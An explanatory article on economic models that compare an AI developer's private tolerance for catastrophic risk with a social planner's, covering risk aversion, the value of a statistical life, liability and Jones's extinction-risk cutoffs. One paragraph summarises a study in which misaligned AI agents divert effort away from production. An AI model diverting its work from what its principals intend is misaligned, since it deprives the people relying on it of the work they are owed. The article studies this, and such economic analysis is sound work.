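# Private and socially optimal risk-taking in economic models of AI development

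## The decision and the economic terms used to describe it

Economic models of AI development compare the risk a company would take with a powerful new AI system and the risk that would be best for everyone the system affects. In many of these models, the company accepts a higher chance of catastrophe than would be best for everyone. Economists use the models to study what causes this difference, how large it is, and whether taxes, liability law or release rules could eliminate it.

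Suppose a company has trained a system far more capable than anything on the market and must decide whether to release it. Releasing it will probably bring faster research, new medicines, cheaper goods and large profits. But with probability p, the system causes a global catastrophe, and in the worst case an existential one, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If the company doesn't release it, life continues much as before.

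A successful release benefits the company's owners, staff and customers, as well as many people who never buy anything from it, such as patients who get a better drug. A catastrophe would hurt everyone alive, including people who never used the system, and if it caused extinction, future generations would never be born. The owners would be harmed too, but they are only a few of the eight billion people at risk. Unless a government intervenes, the company makes the release decision alone.

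AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its October 2026 prospectus for selling shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the abilities of those models may grow faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, named commercial pressure as one reason developers continue to work on a technology they think could cause extinction (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

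### Expected utility and the coefficient γ

Economists need a common scale on which to put the profits, the medicines and the catastrophe. They use utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person, and they compare risky choices by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For the release decision:

expected utility of release = (1 − p) × utility if all goes well + p × utility after a catastrophe

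In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a society weighing faster growth against a risk of extinction. He sets the utility of being dead at zero, an arbitrary choice that means being alive must have positive utility for anyone to prefer it. If the catastrophe kills everyone, its term in the expected utility of release is therefore zero, and release is worthwhile only if (1 − p) times the utility of success exceeds the utility of carrying on as before.

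The decision depends heavily on how much better off people become as they get richer. Jones explained in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), that $1,000 makes a bigger difference to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, measures how fast the value of extra money falls as consumption rises. If a person's consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much to them as before when γ = 1, and a quarter as much when γ = 2.

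The name comes from how people with different values of γ treat gambles. If a coin toss would either double or halve their income, a person with γ = 1 is indifferent to taking it, while a person with γ = 2 declines and would accept only if the chance of doubling were at least two in three.

Jones uses a standard formula, known as constant relative risk aversion, in which the utility of consuming an amount c is

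u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The constant ū represents the value of being alive, and economists choose it to fit data on how people trade off money against danger. As people get richer, utility rises slowly but without limit if γ = 1, while it can never exceed ū if γ is greater than 1. The table shows illustrative calculations from this formula, with present consumption set to 1 and present utility set to 6, which is Jones's starting point.

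| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility at γ = 1 | Utility at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7.39 | 6.75 |
| 8 | 8.08 | 6.88 |
| 16 | 8.77 | 6.94 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 7.00 |

At γ = 1, every doubling of wealth adds 0.69 to utility. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and all later doublings combined add another 0.25, so utility has a ceiling, and even infinite wealth would make life only one sixth better than it is today.

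Suppose that releasing the system would double everyone's consumption but carries a 9% chance of killing everyone. At γ = 1, the expected utility of release is 0.91 × 6.69, or about 6.09, slightly more than people's current utility of 6. At γ = 2, the expected utility of releasing the same system is 0.91 × 6.5, or about 5.92, so release is a mistake.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies and found that they vary widely and that researchers tend to publish the larger ones. After correcting for that bias, they put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. These averages don't settle whether utility has an upper bound, which it does only when γ is above 1. The estimates also fit the AI models only loosely, because the studies separate a person's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift spending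 between years, while Jones's formula uses a single γ for both.

### The value of a statistical life

The 6 in the table comes from evidence about what people will pay for safety. In an example from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It adds up payments for small reductions in risk, and the EPA stresses that it does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

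Jones applies the same $10 million to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Average US consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

The US Department of Transportation uses a higher figure than $10 million. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. For 2023, the year of Jones's working paper, the figure is $13.2 million. If that replaces Jones's $10 million and the rest of the arithmetic stays the same, a year of life is worth a little over eight years of consumption. This reverses the earlier answer at γ = 1. The 9% gamble on a doubling of income is now a bad one, because people have more to lose and the gain is unchanged.

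Applying these numbers to AI raises a deeper problem, because the AI models deal with risks of several percent and incomes many times today's. According to the EPA, its regulations typically change a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 per year. Data on smoke detectors and car safety options fix the utility curve at one point, near present incomes and small risks. The formula and the chosen γ determine the rest of the curve, and no one has observed people making choices at the risks and incomes in the AI models.

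### Externalities and the social planner

So far the calculation has treated society as one person. When a company decides, its choice depends on how much of the loss it counts. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, but the factory owner does not pay to clean it. Extinction risk is an extreme case, because most of the loss would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) says that a person who risks extinction for private gain "will take more risk than is socially optimal".

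AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this with someone who must either deploy the largest model yet built or try to call the project off. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that deploying the model would destroy humanity's future. They care a great deal about that future, though less than ten times as much as about their own career. They therefore consider a 1% chance of losing it less bad than losing a tenth of their career. If calling off the project would set their career back by more than that, they deploy, even if they are not callous, careless or mistaken about the risk.

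*The Security Cost of Intelligence* expresses the same idea in algebra for a much smaller danger. In this 2026 model, a firm decides how widely to deploy AI that could expose it to security breaches. For every dollar a breach costs the firm, outsiders lose another e dollars. The best choice for society is the one the firm would make if its own losses were 1 + e times as large. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, e is 1 and the firm should act as though breaches cost it twice as much. The value of e would be enormous for a catastrophe that kills billions of people.

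A developer may also take more risk because it is less averse to risk. In the SIEPR article, Jones raised the possibility that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems are more tolerant of risk than the average person. This difference in γ would remain even if the entrepreneur personally bore every loss. An externality, by contrast, can lead even a founder with ordinary risk aversion to take too much risk with other people's lives.

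To judge whether a company's risk is "too high", economists compare its choice with that of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises the expected welfare of everyone affected. They can't use the market outcome as the benchmark because it is what they are evaluating. As the economist Justin Wolfers wrote in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), a market creates "an equilibrium, not a moral judgement". In the factory example, the planner adds the cost of the neighbours' soap to the cost of production before deciding how much smoke to allow. If the planner and the company hold the same beliefs about the technology and value money and life in the same way, any difference between their choices comes from whose gains and losses they count.

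None of this assumes that such a planner exists or that governments behave like one. US environmental law, for example, can differ greatly from a planner's approach. According to the EPA, the Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for formal benefit-cost analysis. Part of the Clean Air Act forbids it. Official values of life also change when new officials take over, which would not happen with a planner whose values were fixed. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued reductions in risk to children at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing weak evidence, inconsistency with other agencies, and the appearance of inflating benefits to support regulation (Federal Register 2026).

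The planner's choice can leave some people worse off. A policy passes a benefit-cost test if the winners gain enough that they could in principle compensate the losers, and the EPA notes that the test does not consider how gains and losses are distributed. A planner who adds up utilities can likewise accept losses for some people if others gain more.

Jones's model includes a planner but no developer. It gives a limit on risk that can be compared with a company's choice, but predicting that choice requires another model or an explicit assumption about the company's share of the gains and losses.

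### Where the models and their numbers come from

The method of valuing lives comes from growth theory and health economics. Jones traces it to Sherwin Rosen's work in 1988, 2003 papers by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel and by William Nordhaus, and his own 2007 work with Robert Hall on health spending. In 2016 he applied it to dangerous technologies and argued that as people grow richer, it may be best for them to slow growth or redirect research towards saving lives. The study of private actors who endanger others draws more on the economics of accidents, which Guido Calabresi, Steven Shavell and others developed from the 1960s onwards to analyse how liability rules affect the care people take. Theories of technology races add competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, a planner counts both firms' losses from ruin, while each firm counts only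 its own.

These models depend on the risk of extinction and the size of the gains from AI, and both are very uncertain. Jones considers extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year and calls both "completely made up". Other people's estimates are not much firmer, because there are no past cases to check them against. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

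Jones describes his results as neither predictions nor prescriptions. The models are useful for finding out which assumptions matter, because a reader can change one number, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the decision changes. In the illustrative calculation with a starting utility of 6, a doubling of income justifies an extinction risk of up to about 10% at γ = 1 and 8% at γ = 2, so the choice of γ matters little to someone who expects modest gains from AI. If AI would make everyone sixteen times richer, the limits are about 32% and 14%, and the choice of γ matters far more.

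## When private and social limits on risk come apart

The limits of 10% and 8% on the risk worth taking to double income apply to a planner. A company's limit for releasing the same system would depend on how much of the gain it would receive and how much of the loss it would bear.

### The two cutoffs

Let B be the total benefit to everyone if the release goes well, and H the total harm to everyone in a catastrophe, both compared with not releasing the system. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the planner releases when

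(1 − p) × B ≥ p × H, which is the same as p/(1 − p) ≤ B/H

The odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p), are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The social cutoff is the highest p that passes this test, and it equals B/(B + H). When income doubles at γ = 1, for example, B is 0.69 and H is 6, the whole utility of being alive. The planner accepts odds of up to 0.115, so the social cutoff is about 10%.

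Now suppose the developer receives a fraction a of the benefit, its benefit share, and bears a fraction b of the harm, its loss share. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it releases when

p/(1 − p) ≤ aB/(bH)

The private cutoff is aB/(aB + bH), the highest p that passes this test. Economists call a difference between a private choice and the social one a wedge, and here it is the gap between the two cutoffs.

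The developer's risk limit, measured in odds, is a/b times the planner's, where a is the developer's share of the gains and b is its share of the losses. A company that gets 10% of the gains and bears 2% of the losses accepts odds five times as high as the planner would. If the social cutoff is a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9), the company accepts odds of 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36%. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the winner of a two-firm race takes the whole prize but bears only one of two equal losses, so a is 1 and b is one half. The winner therefore accepts twice the planner's odds if the system costs almost nothing to build.

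The developer takes too much risk only if its share of the gains, a, exceeds its share of the losses, b. A developer that received 1% of the gains and bore 1% of the losses would make the same choice as the planner, even though 99% of the harm would fall on other people. If b exceeds a, the developer is too cautious and holds back systems that the planner would release.

The claim that AI companies will take too much risk therefore needs four premises: the company can lose only a small part of what society would lose, it captures a larger part of the gains, it acts on its own payoff, and nobody can stop it. The premise about gains is easy to overlook because discussions of externalities usually concentrate on harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), for instance, describes data centres and creative work as cases where AI firms benefit while other people bear costs. Whether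 a firm does too much of something also depends on how much other people gain from it.

### How much a developer can lose

A company's owners can't lose more money in it than it is worth. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe killed all 340 million people in the United States and made the company worthless. At $10 million per life, the deaths would amount to a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The owners would lose about 0.05% of that amount, so b is about 0.0005. For Apple, the most valuable company at $5.1 trillion, b would be 0.0015. Economists call such companies judgment-proof, meaning that they are unable to pay for all the harm they might cause. The threat of liability beyond their assets therefore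 does not deter them.

The $3.4 quadrillion figure is crude because it leaves out everyone outside the United States and all future generations, and it applies a price for small risks to the certain death of a whole population. Using the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per life raises the total to $4.8 quadrillion and lowers b to 0.04%. The calculation also leaves out the owners' own lives, which they may value more than their shares.

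Once the harm exceeds what the company owns, a worse catastrophe no longer changes the company's decision, because its owners lose $1.75 trillion whether the system kills one million people or 340 million. The planner's limit on risk keeps falling as the death toll rises, while the company's stays the same. The ratio of the company's limit to the planner's therefore grows in proportion to the size of the disaster.

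### How much of the gain a developer keeps

If the company kept all the gains from its system, a would be 1, and it would accept odds nearly 2,000 times as high as the planner's. But in 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the rest went to consumers. With a at 2.2% and b at 0.05%, a/b is about 43, so the company would accept odds about 43 times as high as the planner's.

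The table converts this into illustrative probabilities. It includes a company that is too cautious (a/b = 0.5) and one with a/b = 10.

| Social cutoff | Private cutoff if a/b = 1/2 | Private cutoff if a/b = 10 | Private cutoff if a/b = 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9% | 30% |
| 10% | 5% | 53% | 83% |

Success must be worth about $34 trillion for the planner to accept a 1% risk of losing $3.4 quadrillion. The company would receive 2.2% of that, or about $750 billion. With $750 billion to gain and $1.75 trillion to lose, the company comes out ahead on average if the chance of catastrophe is below about 30%.

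Nordhaus's estimate, which Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) cite as around 3%, is an average over decades of ordinary innovations, and AI may differ. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, they measured what today's chatbots are worth to the people who use them. In March 2026 they offered each of about 1,900 US users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. They estimated that users would want $124.50 on average, although half would accept about $11. Across 115 million users, that average comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page puts the July 2026 figure at $183 billion.

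Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at about $14.2 billion in 2025. If all of that revenue came from Americans, AI companies would collect about 8% of the value that American consumers get from chatbots, and would keep less as profit after paying for chips and staff. The revenue figure excludes sales to businesses, and the surveys relied on hypothetical answers and did not cover benefits such as faster scientific discovery. The evidence supports a low value of a for current products, but it doesn't show what share a company would keep from a system that did much of the economy's work. That share might be far more than 8% if the company were the only developer, or less if it had close rivals. The factor is proportional to a, so 8% would give a factor of about 150.

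A low benefit share can also make a developer too cautious about smaller disasters. Suppose courts made the company in the illustration pay $10 million for every death until its $1.75 trillion ran out. It could pay in full for up to 175,000 deaths, so b would be 1 for any accident up to that size, and the company would accept only about one forty-fifth of the planner's odds. For larger disasters b shrinks, and it falls below the company's 2.2% benefit share once the harm passes about $80 trillion, or 8 million deaths. The company would therefore be far too cautious about an accident that could kill a thousand people and far too bold about one that could kill everyone. The excess caution depends on strict courts. If the company expected to pay for fewer than one death in 45, it would be too bold about small accidents as well.

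A company can be too cautious about one form of release and too bold about another, because the two shares also depend on which decision it faces. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines whether a lab should publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers. A lab that sells access to its model earns subscription revenue and keeps its users dependent on it. Publishing the weights would let outsiders use the model to strengthen their defences against misuse, but the lab would gain little from that, so it may restrict the model more than a planner would. Another lab might publish too readily because a free model undercuts a competitor's product or becomes the industry standard, while the victims of misuse bear the harm.

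### The same condition for a monopolist

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, derive the condition in a model of a company with no rivals. If its system is safe, the company earns a profit, which they set to 1, and consumers gain an extra amount C. If the system is unsafe, society suffers harm D, of which the company pays L in liability. When it has a single chance to deploy, the company does so if the probability that the system is unsafe is below 1/(1 + L). The planner does so if that probability is below (1 + C)/(1 + C + D). The company's cutoff is the higher of the two exactly when

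D/L > 1 + C

This is the a/b condition in different symbols. The company's profit is 1 out of a total gain of 1 + C, so a is 1/(1 + C), and its share of the harm, b, is L/D. Choi and colleagues also give an equivalent form of the condition, in which the company makes the planner's choice when external harm divided by liability equals consumer surplus divided by profit. For example, if consumers gain $9 for every $1 of profit, the company chooses correctly when others bear $9 of harm for every $1 it pays in liability.

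In the full model, the company has two periods and can test the system privately before releasing it. The test never flags a safe system, but it catches an unsafe one only some of the time. Releasing immediately reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period of harm. The company chooses between releasing immediately, testing first and never releasing. Each choice has its own cutoff, and the company's cutoff, expressed as odds, is always a/b times the planner's. A company whose a exceeds b will therefore skip testing in some cases where a planner would test. The assumption that the company can withdraw an unsafe system fails for extinction, but the result for a single chance to deploy doesn't depend on it.

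The company's incentives match the planner's when its liability is D/(1 + C), which is less than the full harm whenever consumers gain anything. If a company kept 2.2% of the gains and had to pay for all the harm, it would refuse many releases that would benefit society. In the illustration with 340 million deaths, the correct liability would be 2.2% of $3.4 quadrillion, or about $75 trillion, which is still 43 times what the company is worth. Choi and colleagues find that two rivals may release too early even when liability is at the correct level.

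These results concern whether to release a system. When investors choose how much AI to build, private and social returns can differ for several reasons, and no single ratio of a to b describes all of them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who install AI capacity while misaligned AI agents divert some of their effort away from production. An extra unit of capacity changes wages and raises a risk that everyone shares, and both changes encourage more diversion. It also makes a common loss more likely, which threatens income from production. A planner who took these effects into account would pay the same installation costs as the investors but expect a smaller benefit from each extra unit.

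### Whether the developer counts only its own payoff

The people who run AI companies may care about strangers, and even slight concern can greatly narrow the gap between private and social limits on risk when most of the loss falls on others. In the illustration with a factor of 43, suppose the company values each dollar that others gain or lose at one cent of its own money. Its effective benefit share rises from 2.2% to about 3.2%, while its effective loss share rises from 0.05% to about 1.05%, so the factor drops from 43 to about 3. If the company values each of those dollars at ten cents, the factor drops to about 1.2.

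Valuing benefits to strangers at one cent on the dollar is more generous than it sounds. It means giving up $1 million whenever that would bring strangers more than $100 million in benefits, and counting the deaths of 340 million people as a $34 trillion loss, about 19 times the company's value. AI Impacts points out that few people give away much of their money, even though the poor would gain more from it. At a tenth of a cent on the dollar, the factor would still be about 15.

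Customers' private incentives can also differ from what is best for society. In another AI Impacts example, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. They believe that handing resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and they care about this. But their own case adds only slightly to the problem, so they are unwilling to pay $9,900 more to avoid it. If many customers made the same choice, they would increase the developer's profits from a technology they would rather see less of.

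### Whether anyone can stop the developer

A regulator who shared the planner's values and could block a release would prevent the excess risk. The developer might still want to release at a 30% risk, but the regulator would block any release with a risk above the social cutoff. A veto would not help if the developer were too cautious, because it can't make a company release anything. To get a release, the government would have to pay the company or limit its liability.

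Real governments may not have the planner's values. In a text published by the Australian Treasury (May 2026), minister Andrew Leigh argues that governments, like markets, are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk. One reason is that much of the benefit goes to future generations, who can't vote or pay for it today. Another is that safety from extinction is a global public good, so a country that pays for it protects every other country for free.

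The formula for a developer also applies to a national government. If the United States government counted only American lives and valued them equally, its loss share in human extinction would be about 4%, because the country has about 4% of the world's people. It would allow too much risk if Americans expected more than 4% of the gains from AI, which seems likely when the leading companies are American. Its wedge would still be much smaller than the company's in the illustration.

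### Recklessness, mistaken beliefs and moral hazard

A developer can have a large wedge without being reckless, in the sense of ignoring dangers to itself or skipping precautions that would save it money. The firm in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* spends on security, deploys less AI than it would if breaches were impossible, and reduces deployment further as the possible losses grow. It can still deploy more than a planner would, because a breach also harms outsiders. The model includes harm to outsiders but no benefits to them, which amounts to setting a at 1, so it cannot produce a firm that is too cautious.

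The gap between the private and social cutoffs does not depend on a mistake about the risk, because both cutoffs apply to the same probability p. A developer with a private cutoff of 30% who correctly estimates the risk at 20% would knowingly release a system even if the social cutoff were 1%. Better evidence would change the decision only if the developer had misjudged the risk. For example, a developer who thinks the risk is 1% when it is really 40% may release a system against its own interests. Such mistakes become more dangerous when several developers can act alone, because the most optimistic of them may decide for everyone.

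Moral hazard more closely resembles the wedge between private and social limits on risk. In the ordinary case, someone takes less care because another party has agreed to cover the loss and can't see what they do. A driver with theft insurance might leave the car unlocked. The insurer can respond by charging more or making the driver pay the first $500 of any claim. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no contract with the developer, so they can't charge it a premium or refuse to cover it. Even if they could watch every test and read every internal report, the developer would still have only $1.75 trillion to lose. Secrecy can make matters worse, since a company that bears little of the harm has little reason to pay for precautions that nobody outside can check.

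## How much risk a planner would accept for faster growth

A developer's limit on risk is a multiple of the planner's, so we need a figure for the planner's limit to say whether a 5% or a 30% chance of extinction is excessive. Jones (2024) calculated such figures with two models in *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of the 2023 working paper. The planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI in one model and whether to use it at all in the other.

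### Choosing how long to run the AI

In the first model, each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and brings a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses the number of years, T. Consumption per person then ends up at c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Survivors consume c for ever, with no further growth. Expected welfare is

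e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the number of people and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare.

To find the best T, consider one more year of use. It raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c) to each person, where u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption. With probability δ, it also costs each person u(c), the whole utility of being alive. The extra year is worthwhile as long as

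δ × u(c) ≤ g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) ≤ g/δ

The planner therefore runs the AI until v(c) equals g/δ. The population size N and the discount rate ρ multiply the gain and the loss equally, so the answer depends on neither. Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, noted this in its summary of a talk by Jones.

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at about 6, the figure derived earlier from a $10 million value of a statistical life. With today's consumption set to 1, marginal utility is also 1, so u starts at about 6 too.

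Jones tries g = 10%, five times the average US growth rate over the past 150 years, and δ = 1%. Then g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. At γ = 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4. This means multiplying consumption by e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at a risk of 1% a year is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

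At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner switches the AI off after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2%. With a higher γ, a year of life gains value faster relative to consumption as people get richer, so the risk outweighs the benefit of further growth sooner.

If the annual risk δ is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life, v, starts at 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. This holds whether γ is 1, 2 or 3, because γ only affects how v changes as people become richer. With 10% growth, starting is worthwhile if the annual risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. At γ = 1, raising the annual risk from 1% to about 1.7% reduces the optimal period of use from 40 years to zero.

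The value of life has a similar effect. If a statistical life is worth $13.2 million, the Department of Transportation's figure for 2023, v starts a little above 8. With γ = 1 and δ = 1%, an illustrative calculation gives about 17 years of use and a 16% chance of extinction, so raising the value of life by a third cuts the accepted risk in half.

In this model, 33% is the planner's preferred level of risk, not the social cutoff, which is the most risk the planner would tolerate. If the 55-fold increase were a single take-it-or-leave-it gamble, the planner at γ = 1 would accept a risk of up to 40%, because a 60% chance of a utility of 10 is as good as a utility of 6 for certain.

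The first model also overstates the benefit of AI, because it assumes the economy doesn't grow when the AI is off. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a commentary on Jones's paper, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over time. With γ close to 1, the best period of use drops from 37 years to 15. In an illustrative calculation with γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, it is best not to use the AI at all. A year of running it adds eight percentage points of growth, which raises utility by about 2.0 units, while a 1% chance of losing the whole future lowers expected utility by about 3.2.

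### A single chance of extinction

Before the first atomic test, physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that the chance was very small. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) uses the term "Oppenheimer question" for how small that chance would have to be to justify the test. The second model applies this question to AI.

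Adopting the AI brings an immediate, one-time probability δ that everyone dies. If they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year for ever. Without the AI it grows at 2%. The planner compares total discounted utility in the two cases, and adoption is worthwhile if δ is below

δ* = 1 − (utility without AI)/(utility with AI)

This δ* is the social cutoff. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and that the discount rate net of the birth rate is also 1%. The effective discount rate, r, is the sum of the two, 2%.

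When γ is above 1, total utility per person can be written as a maximum minus a shortfall:

ū/r − [1/(γ−1)] / [r + (γ−1)g]

The first term is the value of living at the utility ceiling from today on. The second is the amount people lose by starting below the ceiling, and it shrinks as growth speeds up. At γ = 2 the ceiling ū is 7, so the first term is 7/0.02, or 350. With 2% growth, the second term is 25 and the total is 325. With 10% growth, the second term is 8.3 and the total is 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

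These are the paper's cutoffs, including those for cases where AI makes consumption infinite immediately (a singularity) or halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth barely raises the cutoff when utility has a ceiling. At γ = 2, ordinary growth without AI already gives people a utility of 325 out of a maximum of 350. Infinite wealth would add the remaining 25, but 10% growth would already add two-thirds of that. The planner won't risk 325 to gain 25 unless the odds are very good. At γ = 3, people are even closer to their ceiling today, and the cutoff for infinite wealth is only 2.6%.

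At γ = 1, utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption gives infinite utility and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

### How the value of life moves the cutoff

For a singularity that leaves the death rate unchanged, the cutoff has a simple formula:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r)

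Here v is today's value of a year of life and g₀ is growth without AI. The first fraction is the gap between people's current position and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. At γ = 2 and v = 6, people have 6 out of a possible 7, so the gap is one seventh. The second fraction is the share of that gap that ordinary growth would leave open. With g₀ and r both at 2%, ordinary growth closes half the gap after discounting. A singularity would therefore add one fourteenth of the ceiling, or 7.1%.

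The table gives illustrative results from the formula for three values of v. The second column shows the value of a statistical life that each v would imply for someone with 40 years to live and annual consumption of $40,000.

| v | Value of a statistical life | Cutoff at γ = 2 | Cutoff at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about $5 million | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| 6 | about $10 million | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 12 | about $19 million | 3.8% | 1.3% |

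Doubling the value of life roughly halves the cutoff. Raising γ from 2 to 3 cuts it by somewhat more than half. Official US values of life differ by much less than a factor of two, so they add less uncertainty to this formula than γ does.

Some models use a far higher value of life, though not by deliberate choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also compares a planner's welfare with and without a risky AI. With a risk aversion coefficient of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (The paper's text prints this as 0.0028%, but its table and equations give 0.28%.) With a coefficient of 2, the limit is about one in 87,000.

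These limits come mostly from the way the model values life, so they are weaker support for caution than they seem. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence level and do not fit a separate constant to data on what people pay for safety. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At a coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's consumption figure. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and every other assumption stayed the same, the limit would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

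### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore considers an AI that also halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. Halving the death rate raises the cutoff at 10% growth from 4.9% to 29% when γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ = 3.

Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate, not from higher income. With a 1% death rate and a 1% discount rate, a person can expect 50 discounted years of life. Cutting the death rate to 0.5% raises that to about 67. Even with no gain in income, the person would accept a 25% risk of immediate death, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points.

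A person who is already rich gains little from becoming twice as rich, but a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units". If an AI cut a person's annual chance of dying from disease by half a percentage point and added half a point of extinction risk, that person would be as likely to die as before.

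The result depends on what would happen without the AI. In the model, the death rate stays at 1% for ever unless the planner takes the gamble. If ordinary medicine would halve that rate in 20 years anyway, the cutoff falls from 29% to about 12% in an illustrative calculation with γ = 2, because the AI would only make longer lives possible sooner. A planner who expects medicine to make great progress without advanced AI therefore has much less reason to accept a one-in-four risk.

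There is also a dispute about how much the planner should value additional people. In Jones's model, the birth rate stays the same, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and the planner counts every additional person in full. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) considers a case where AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. A planner who counts everyone in full accepts an extinction risk of 52%, while one for whom each additional person adds less to welfare than the last accepts only 8%.

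That objection is weaker against the 25–30% range than it first appears, because the same calculation applies to a person alive today who cares about nobody else, discounts the future at 1% a year, and faces the same death rates. No unborn people enter that calculation. But this person would see a catastrophe as no worse than any other cause of death, even though everyone else dies too. A planner who cares about future generations has more to lose and more to gain, and a lower discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff.

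### Developers, safety research and waiting

Neither model includes companies or describes how an AI laboratory makes decisions. Jones (2025) does note in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, slides from an October talk, that AI laboratories "do not internalize the risks to all of us".

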